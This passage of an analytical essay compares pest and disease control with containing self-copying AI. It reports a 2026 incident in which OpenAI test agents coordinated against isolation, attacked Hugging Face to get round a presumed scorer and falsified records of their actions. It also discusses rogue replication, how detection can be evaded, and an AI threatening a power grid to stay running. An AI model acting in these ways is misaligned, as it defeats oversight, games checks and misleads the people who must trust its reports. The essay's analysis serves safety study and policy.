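Farmers then spread the disease themselves. They minced the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders, poured the diluted mixture over bait and scattered it on their land. Ministry staff converged on four farms, but the Otago Daily Times' *1997* reported that the staff privately said eradication would be impossible.

The virus killed many rabbits at first. But Jack Craw, a biosecurity manager at the Auckland Regional Council, told the NZ Herald that the release "wasn't done well" and in some cases had only made rabbits immune. Very young rabbits usually survive the infection and are then immune, so a badly timed release can protect the next generation of breeders. By 2007 rabbits were showing signs of immunity, and some farmers had gone back to poison. A coordinated release of the same virus might have killed more rabbits.

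The government could not control the rabbits or direct the people trying to kill them, though the smuggling was foreseeable. The newspaper report *Illegal introduction of virus?* records that, years earlier, the head of the national pest council had warned that farmers would bring in myxomatosis illegally if the government refused it. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment called the 1997 importation "highly probable". By then farmers were paying the full cost of control and had watched six years of research into the virus, while ministers kept telling them that they needed something better than poison.

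Poison has caused similar disputes. New Zealand relies heavily on the poison 1080 to control possums and rabbits, and uses more of it than any other country. Widespread complaints about dropping it from aircraft led to an official investigation in 1994, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *Possum management in New Zealand, critical issues in 1998* (1998). The investigators found 1080 valuable but advised against relying on it in the long term. One concern was that possums might learn to avoid the bait, and another was that foreign customers might not see a country that used so much poison as "clean and green".

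### Side effects as a limit on force

These objections are partly about public opinion, but a method can also destroy what it is meant to protect. Suppose one dose of poison kills 99 percent of the rats in a forest and a few of its birds, while a stronger dose kills every rat and most of the birds. Killing all the rats is worth 100, and killing 99 percent is worth 70, because the rats will come back. If the bird deaths count as a loss of 5 at the lower dose and 60 at the higher one, the lower dose is better, by 65 to 40. Someone who cared nothing for birds would compare 70 with 100 and choose the stronger dose. Both people have the same poison and understand it equally well, but only the one who doesn't care about birds eradicates the rats.

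In the nineteenth century, settlers in New Zealand released stoats, weasels and ferrets to eat rabbits, but the animals also ate native birds. According to Wells, in *The Fall and Fall in the Legal Status of Mustelids*, they were protected by law at first, lost part of that protection in 1903, and were officially classified as vermin about fifty years later.

Even successful control can have unwelcome results. In 1980 Mike Braysher eradicated the rabbits on Bowen Island, south of Sydney, to leave more burrows for penguins and shearwaters. The rabbits had been keeping down kikuyu, an introduced grass. Once the rabbits were gone, the grass spread quickly over the ground the birds needed.

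### Wars between unequal powers

Political scientists have studied the effects of cost and division most closely in wars. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war in 1946, nearly 200,000 French troops could not keep it. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains such defeats by what each side had at stake. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so the larger power's survival was never at stake, and the war had to compete with every other use of money and lives. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up less than 0.25 percent of the US population. The insurgents only had to last until the other side's public or leaders gave up.

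This resembles the life–dinner principle, but the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft doubts that stakes are the main explanation. Powerful states sometimes act as if their survival depended on a distant war, and some wars against weak opponents end quickly. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), he examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and won more often as time went on.

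Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by the strategies the two sides used. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while a side using an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will through guerrilla war or attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used different kinds. Wars of the second type also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7.

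Those percentages seem less decisive given the number of wars behind them. A table from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces, lists 151 wars in which the two sides used matching strategies and only 22 in which they used different ones. By those percentages, the weaker side won about 35 wars of the first kind and 14 of the second, so most of its victories came where the theory predicts defeat. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The data are good evidence that superior resources often fail to bring control, but they are weaker evidence about why this happens.

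Some stronger sides won by causing destruction that others would not accept. In the Caucasus, the Russian army could not defeat fighters who struck from the forests of Chechnya, so it cut down most of the forest, and resistance collapsed in 1859. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would mean something close to genocide. But brutality can create opponents. French repression in Algeria united much of the population behind the rebels, and the army's use of torture turned many people in France against the war.

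Both sides in these wars were human, so the results reflect differences in resolve, resources and strategy rather than in intelligence. They help explain why an able controller can fail, but they cannot show how much control a large advantage in intelligence would give.

### United and divided controllers

A controller with a single aim and little concern for side effects would avoid many of these difficulties. It could ration antibiotics, shut down the rabbit trade, use the stronger poison and keep funding the work after the last sighting. It might succeed where humanity has failed, even if it were no more intelligent than people. The emus and the return of screwworm are therefore poor evidence that an AI of this kind would fail. The rabbits and bacteria are better evidence, because determination alone would not have supplied the methods people lacked. Even a ruthless controller would have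 to spare whatever it needed for its own purposes.

Controllers who disagree with one another can fail even with every technical advantage. New Zealand had the rabbit virus, the scientists and farmers desperate to use it, but the release left some rabbits immune. People trying to control an AI would also be divided, since the companies that build AI compete with one another. An AI would have the same problem if its copies had different goals.

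## Controlling an AI that runs as many copies

A company that has trained an AI model can easily run thousands of copies of it at once, and many companies do. Such a system is a many-instance AI, whether or not its copies coordinate. The company can normally switch the copies off, because it started them on computers that it owns or rents. If copies ran elsewhere without permission and could start more copies themselves, the company's position would be closer to that of an Australian farmer trying to control rabbits.

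### Copying speed

Suppose unauthorised copies of a model double in number every day, and people search for them once a week. Each copy becomes 2⁷, or 128, between searches, so the weekly growth factor λ is 128. To prevent growth, each search must remove at least 127 of every 128 copies, a removal threshold (1 − 1/λ) of about 99.2 percent.

Searches that fall slightly short of this fail to shrink the population. Suppose 100 copies are left after the first search. If each later search removes 99 percent of the copies, the population grows by 28 percent a week and reaches almost 1,200 after ten weeks. If each removes 99.5 percent, the population shrinks by 36 percent a week, and about one copy is left after ten weeks.

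Searching more often makes the task much easier. If the copies double every *d* days and people search every *T* days, the threshold is

1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*).

If the copies doubled every day, a daily search would have to remove only half of them to stop their number from growing. If they took 30 days to double, a weekly search would have to remove only about 15 percent. Unlike poisoning rabbits across a whole continent, automatic checks on a computer can run all the time.

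Nobody knows how fast unauthorised copies would multiply. Copying a file is quick, but a large model runs only on powerful, expensive machines. If each copy needed eight specialised chips and the number of copies doubled daily, starting from one, they would need more than eight million chips after 20 days. The copies would run short of chips long before that. The chips' owners pay for the electricity, so they have a reason to notice unexplained use. The few companies that make these chips, and cloud companies, could also check their customers more carefully, which would make the shortage worse.

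### Dispersal and detection

The owner of a computer can easily list the programs running on it, but inspecting enough computers is difficult. If the copies double daily and more than one in 128 is on a machine that nobody inspects, the population will grow even if a weekly search finds and deletes all the rest. The uninspected machines might belong to a careless company or be in a country that refuses to cooperate. If there were only a few of them, they would soon fill up, but copies could keep spreading from them to machines that people had already cleared, just as rabbits return from a neighbour's land.

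Unauthorised copies may also look like ordinary programs. Suppose a group of data centres runs 10 million programs, and 100 of them are unauthorised copies. A detector catches 99 percent of the copies but also flags one legitimate program in a thousand. It finds 99 copies and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the programs it flags are unauthorised copies. Shutting down everything it flags would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

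*Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting AI systems outside human control, points out that security specialists' usual frameworks assume attackers have human motives and work at human speed, within the limits of human organisations. Police can often find an illegal business by following or questioning its staff, but a group of AI copies may have no staff.

### Identical copies

Identical copies share their weaknesses, which can help the people trying to remove them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each attempt to shut one down has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of removing every copy is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the copies are identical and in identical circumstances, the attempt works on all of them or on none, so the chance of removing every copy is 99 percent, and the chance that they all survive is 1 percent. Real copies would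 fall somewhere between these extremes, because they run on different machines and do different tasks.

Many resistant mutants in bacteria arise from errors in copying DNA, but computers copy files almost perfectly. A billion exact copies of a model would stay identical unless a person or another program changed them.

People can easily make such changes to a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Users can then run and modify the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall it. Developers that keep their weights private control nearly all copying of their models, unless someone steals the weights.

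### Inherited differences

An evolvable AI makes copies of itself with inherited differences that affect how many further copies each one leaves. These differences can lie outside the model's weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made a population of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) evolve without changing the underlying language model. The 20 agents in each run differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

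In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for answering. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced that agent with a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of a successful agent's prompt.

In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round, for a net loss of 209 units. At that rate, an agent that started with 1,000 units would be bankrupt by the fifth round. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 percent. Although nobody had rewarded wrong answers, accuracy fell because agents that wrote out less of their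 working made more mistakes.

The agents did not know the market's rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. In a third version, where removals were random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise was not statistically significant, but the rewording may have favoured careful answers. This would explain some of the improvement in the first market but none of the fall in the second. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, all the final agents descended from a single one of the original 20. Selection can therefore act on prompts alone and change a trait that nobody was trying to change. However, the researchers' program made every replacement, so the agents did not copy themselves.

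AI systems could also change their successors deliberately. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, contrasts the random mutations of DNA with the strongly directed changes that an AI would make when designing its descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can adapt to new conditions:

- In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the population changes only because some leave more descendants than others.
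- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and pass on what they have learned.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also make several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

In Lo and Zhao's model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start. Learning removes this limit, and testing variants speeds up adaptation further. Adding more variants has diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, going from 10 to 100 only about doubles the gain in speed. If whoever directs the process uses a test that rewards the wrong behaviour, more variants only bring the population to that behaviour sooner.

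An AI that designed its own changes might also prepare for a second control measure, which bacteria facing two drugs cannot do. The history of pest control is probably too encouraging a guide, because people may not have the large advantage in intelligence over AI copies that they had over every pest and disease.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI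 systems.

The test unintentionally included many impossible tasks, and agents given these looked for other ways to get a passing score. They assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up.

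Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved some things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Some agents acted as coordinators, assigning work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others.

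New practices spread by imitation. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and this time the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys.

The agents sometimes failed to coordinate. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied in time. Another told the others to leave its files alone, but later found that something had since changed them.

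Because the agents could communicate, discoveries spread much faster than a mutation, which becomes common only as its carriers outbreed their neighbours. After one agent announced a breakthrough, the share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations mathematically and assumes that copies from the same lineage act independently, although its discussion notes that real copies may coordinate. The example of copies that double daily also leaves out coordination. Copies that shared information could become harder to find after each search, even if none of them had inherited anything new.

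The agents also shared habits, because about 95 percent of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. It restarted its experiments the next day, and new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first launches. The old messages were gone, so the new agents could not have learned to do this from them. Deleting the board had not removed the model's tendency to seek out other agents. Still, the copies did not all behave alike. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the reasoning of an agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

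People kept important advantages throughout, because the agents depended on computers and passwords that people could take away. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven leading coordinators that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents. The next day Hugging Face cut off the agents still running. One of them misread the error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

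Finding out what had happened was much harder than stopping it. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, most of them extremely long. They used about $400,000 worth of AI computing over six days and relied heavily on AI agents that made frequent mistakes. In parts of about 7 percent of the records, an agent had falsified what it was doing. The investigators found cases that were small and obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. So people can inspect the computers that AI copies run on, but may not be able to trust or understand everything they find.

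The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model can coordinate on a large scale even when their developer intends to keep them apart. It is not evidence of natural selection, because OpenAI launched every agent and the agents did not leave modified descendants. The practices on the message board did vary and spread, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme, but this is closer to cumulative culture than to the evolution of resistance. Some agents were also willing to sacrifice their own task, which has a simpler explanation than evolution. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

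Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company within about six months. This is a personal forecast, and the attack involved no such deployment. Cotra notes that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer.

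### Rogue replication

The agents in July ran on computers that OpenAI had provided. AI systems that can keep themselves running without a developer are a greater worry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "autonomous replication" for the ability to earn money, obtain computers, run copies on them and adapt to obstacles without human help. A developer could not stop these copies by shutting down its own servers.

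*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 article from METR, describes this danger. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents, but they disagreed about whether such agents would reach a large scale. One reason for doubt is that rogue agents would have to earn money for computers by competing with people and companies that could use equally good AI openly. Their hardware would also fall behind if chip makers became more careful about whom they sold to. On the other hand, the agents would need no human staff and could work around the clock.

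The disagreement over scale matters because a population of copies can be hard to eradicate and still be too small to do much harm. A few thousand rogue copies scattered over many countries might survive for years, but they would need far more computers, or access to something important, to threaten a country.

Estimates of what AI systems can do go out of date quickly. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. By November 2026, METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. The threshold is only a rough guide, though,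 because completing a long software task is different from surviving people's attempts to shut the system down.

### The debate over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the journal PNAS published a paper on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They see dangers both in "breeder" settings, where people decide which systems to copy, and in "ecosystem" settings, where systems reproduce without human control.

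On one view, any control over an ecosystem that is less than 100 percent effective will select for variants that escape it. This claim is too strong, since incomplete control eradicated smallpox and penicillin still works against strep throat. Incomplete control can succeed if it removes its targets faster than they multiply and no resistant variant appears in time. The second condition would be harder to meet with AI, because people or AI systems could produce a resistant variant on purpose.

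The danger in a breeder setting comes from the traits people select for. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits such as milk or meat, which don't help them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI developers select for intelligence, which could make their systems better at deceiving people and evading control. Breeding would then gradually remove the advantage that lets people control other species.

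The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are less worried. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), they argue that people are domesticating AI, because they choose with foresight which systems to keep and generally prefer helpful, obedient ones. Such selection need not favour selfishness, even in a fiercely competitive market. They agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

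In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers the point about intelligence by noting that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can become much better at a task without acquiring a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that use computers, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent may have access to files, passwords and the internet.

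The two sides also disagree about open weights. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the result looks less like farming and more like ecology. Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Nobody centrally directed the breeding of dogs or medieval crops, and people with different tastes bred dogs in many different directions. Breeding of this kind makes it less likely that most AI systems will become selfish, but a single careless owner may be enough to start a feral population. The release of wild rabbits at Barwon Park started one in Australia, although most settlers took no part in it.

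Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice, and that people would find it very hard to eradicate them. He expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. In pest control this would be called suppression, and people would have to keep working at it. The comparison with computer viruses is reassuring only if the defenders stay ahead. So far they have faced viruses that human programmers wrote, whereas a population of feral AI systems could study the defences for itself.

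The July incident exposes a gap in the argument from domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that test, most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they roam and choose their own mates. OpenAI's agents were fully domesticated, since they existed only because the company had launched them, yet they attacked another company. Control over reproduction lets people limit how many agents exist, but it does not by itself let them contain or direct those agents.

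The incident fits other parts of Boudry's view quite well. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake or had evolved an instinct to survive. Some gave up their own chance of passing. However, an unselfish AI system can still cause harm if it pursues an assigned goal by means that nobody approved.

### The July exchange and measurable thresholds

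On 2 July, six days before the agents set up their main message board, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry on the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, along with their reply. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act to prevent serious or irreversible harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. They also cite tests in which AI systems had already copied themselves, in some cases without permission. They accept that the copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

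They also argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and may miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will fail about ten times.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misjudged a puppy had one dangerous dog, whereas a developer who misjudges a model may run a million copies with the same fault. Boudry has a better case against the precautionary principle, which can ignore the harm of doing without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air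 pollution.

Despite these differences, Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. The main disagreement is therefore about how close the danger is, which is hard to settle without agreed measurements.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published eight days after the exchange, propose a way to make the danger measurable. They would have regulators ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment covers five properties, which both the July incident and the simulated market had only in part:

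| Property | July 2026 incident | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Starts new copies on its own | No, OpenAI launched the agents | No, the researchers' program did |
| Passes on changes | Partly, through messages that later agents read | Yes, through prompts |
| Produces variation | Yes, in tools and conventions | Yes, through rewording |
| Faces selection | Partly, as agents copied some conventions and ignored others | Yes, through bankruptcy |
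| Can act on outside systems | Yes | No, it could only submit answers |

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories, tools and modifications came from. The records would help people trace a fault from one copy to its relatives, as genetic tests helped trace the rats on Henderson Island. Release would also depend on conditions such as preventing agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and having them pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations.

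Most of these conditions are prohibitions, not numerical thresholds. Regulators could add a limit on the average number of new working copies that one unauthorised copy starts before someone removes it, a measure modelled on R₀ for diseases. They would aim to keep this number below 1, however quickly each copy can be made. Faster detection, scarcer chips and fewer uninspected machines would all reduce it. It would be hard to estimate because no test network can reproduce the whole internet and a model might behave differently during a test.

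## How far greater intelligence would carry an AI against people

An AI that tried to control people would face a very different opponent from rabbits or bacteria. People in some ways resemble the animals that humans wiped out, but in other ways they are unlike anything humans have tried to control.

### People as the party to be controlled

People breed slowly. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America known for large families, grew by about 4 percent a year in the early twentieth century, which is close to the fastest growth any human population has sustained. At that rate the growth factor is 1.04 and the removal threshold is just under 4 percent a year, much nearer to a mammoth's than a rabbit's. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so people could not evolve a defence against a threat that developed over months.

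People are also easy to find. Most live in towns and carry phones that transmit their position. They rely on shared systems for electricity, water, food and payments, so damage to a few sites can affect millions of people at once. Passenger pigeons had a similar weakness, because they nested in enormous colonies.

On the other hand, there are more than eight billion people, spread over every continent. Numbers did little to protect the pigeons, which couldn't warn one another about hunters arriving by train. People can learn to avoid a poison by reading a warning, while a rat usually has to taste it. A failed attack in one country could put the rest of the world on guard within hours. Both sides would learn during a struggle with an AI, whereas pests mostly adapted to humans by evolving.

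People also do most of the work an AI depends on, such as making computer chips, maintaining power stations and repairing data centres. The soldiers at Campion, by contrast, did not depend on the emus for their ammunition. An AI that harmed too many people would soon lose its electricity, unless machines could already do this work. This protection will weaken as companies automate those jobs.

Since the animal cases point both ways, it helps to look at contests where skill and other advantages can vary separately.

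### Chess with a piece missing

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, so a game on equal terms no longer shows how much their extra skill is worth. One way to measure it is to have the program start without one of its pieces, which players call giving odds. If a program without a rook scores 50 percent against someone, its extra skill is worth a rook against that person.

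Chess ratings put players on a common scale. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. International masters are usually rated about 2400, grandmasters 2500 or more, and the world's best players about 2800.

Leela is a free chess program whose developers have trained special versions for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early success against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, describes Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*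 (2026) give newer results.

| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
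| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Its queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |
| Its queen | Very little | Nakamura | Drawn |

In Jerusalem, Leela played without one of its rooks and scored 71 percent, about what a player rated 2321 would score with all the pieces. It moved quickly and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Many of its opponents were teenagers or young adults who may have been stronger than their ratings. No player whose accuracy was below 97 percent, as measured by another chess program, beat Leela at rook odds, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela with an extra rook,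 and about 2600 with an extra knight.

Thinking time makes a large difference. Leela's rating at rook odds was about 600 points higher in fast games than in slow ones. The 2026 challenge offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Early on, Leela scored more than 86 percent against the masters who tried. The Leela Chess Zero project then gave players one more second per move, and Leela's rating dropped by more than 100 points, although some of the players had also gained experience by then. Xiong eventually won the prize, though he lost more games than he won on his first day, and no other grandmaster came close.

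A large enough handicap still defeats any amount of skill. A player with only a king, however brilliant, loses to a king and queen if the opponent knows a simple technique. Even starting without a knight can be too large a handicap in a slow game. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won a slow match against the chess engine Leela, which played without one of its knights.

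The organisers also barred the humans from using chess programs. A grandmaster with an extra rook and a strong program would almost never lose to Leela. Grace argues more generally that an advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the time. In a real conflict those tools would narrow the gap, as long as they worked for their owners and not the other side.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

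In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. By 2023 their program was winning more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it.

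It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but the team then trained new attackers that won most of their games against all three, usually with another version of the ring trick.

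So a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a much poorer player can exploit. People might find similar weaknesses in an AI that threatened them. But Wang and colleagues found this one by having their program play an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. Developers can do the same with an AI model in a laboratory. People in a conflict with an AI would get far fewer attempts, and the AI might notice the first one.

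### Numbers and Lanchester's laws

In chess and Go, players take turns making one move each, but an AI and humanity could differ greatly in numbers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two forces, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one member of each force can put enemies out of action.

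Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on two sides of a battle, and *a* and *b* the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemies. If every unit can aim at any enemy, *B* falls at the rate *aA*, and *A* falls at the rate *bB*. The difference *aA*² − *bB*² then stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger product of unit quality and squared numbers wins. Under this square law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs units that are each a hundred times as effective as the enemy's to break even.

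The linear law applies when only equal numbers can fight at once, as in a series of duels or a narrow pass. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because each shot is less likely to hit as targets become scarcer. In both cases *aA* − *bB* stays constant, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs only a tenfold advantage in individual effectiveness to match its opponent.

Suppose 100 machines fight 1,000 people, and each machine is fifty times as effective as a person. Under the square law, where many people can attack one machine at once, the machines lose and about 707 people are left. Under the linear law, where each machine fights one person at a time, the machines win, losing only 20.

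The machines could also win under the square law by fighting the people in ten groups of 100, one group at a time. About 89 machines would survive. Division among people could therefore help an AI as much as a large improvement in its own abilities. Under the square law, doubling the number of machines helps as much as making each one four times as effective, so an AI that can run many copies may gain more from numbers than from intelligence. The copies would still need computers, and in a physical fight they would also need bodies or weapons.

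Real battles often fit neither law well, because soldiers retreat, hide and receive reinforcements. The laws fit cyberattacks even less well, because exploiting one flaw can disable thousands of machines however many people defend them. They are most useful as a warning against assuming that a fighter who is ten times better can hold off ten times as many opponents.

### Prediction and long plans

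An AI might avoid an open fight by predicting what people will do and planning around it. How much better than people it could become at this depends on headroom, Grace's term for the room for improvement above human performance. Competitive tasks such as chess have a lot of headroom. Weather forecasting probably has much less, because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its present state grow rapidly.

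If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size, the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add only another ten days, and instruments a million times as precise would add twenty. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow even faster, so the gain would be smaller. More intelligence can improve the instruments and the calculations, but each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

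Nobody knows how chaotic human behaviour is. People are quite predictable in some ways, such as when they go to work, but a chance meeting can change someone's career. An AI could probably predict a crowd's average response much better than one person's decisions months ahead.

Control does not always require long predictions, though. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. Similarly, an AI that could watch people and adjust its actions would need to predict only a short way ahead. Chaos is a greater obstacle to a plan that depends on a long series of events and leaves no chance to correct mistakes. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If the AI can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 82 percent. But a failed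 attempt to deceive a bank or a security guard may raise the alarm and prevent a second attempt.

Thinking also cannot replace all the other work in a project. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, was among them. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might shorten such a project, but it probably could not do the work of the whole workforce by itself. The argument is weaker for thousands of cooperating copies of such a system, though they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

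### Commitment in Chicken

In the game of chicken, foresight can be a disadvantage. Suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. A driver who thinks the opponent will go straight with probability *p* can expect −*p* from swerving and 1 − 101*p* from going straight. Swerving is better whenever *p* is above 1 percent, so a rational driver gives way to anyone who has visibly committed to going straight.

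A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that cold-war strategists applied this logic to nuclear weapons. Once an enemy has attacked, retaliating gains nothing, so a threat to retaliate may not be credible. Some strategists therefore argued for automatic systems that would give no human a chance to reconsider. Such a system needs less intelligence than one that weighs its options, but a false alarm could cause it to start a war.

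People could deter an AI by committing in advance to a penalty. For example, governments could arrange for a data centre to lose power automatically whenever its AI system interfered with the monitoring equipment. An AI that wanted to keep running would then have a reason to leave the equipment alone, however intelligent it was.

This works only if the AI knows about the arrangement, cannot disable it and has something to lose. An AI with copies elsewhere might accept the loss of one data centre. The AI could also commit first. If it had credibly arranged to damage a power grid unless people left the AI running, people would have to swerve. Chicken therefore favours whichever side commits first and convinces the other that it has, and greater intelligence might help with both.

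### Hawking's cat and hired help

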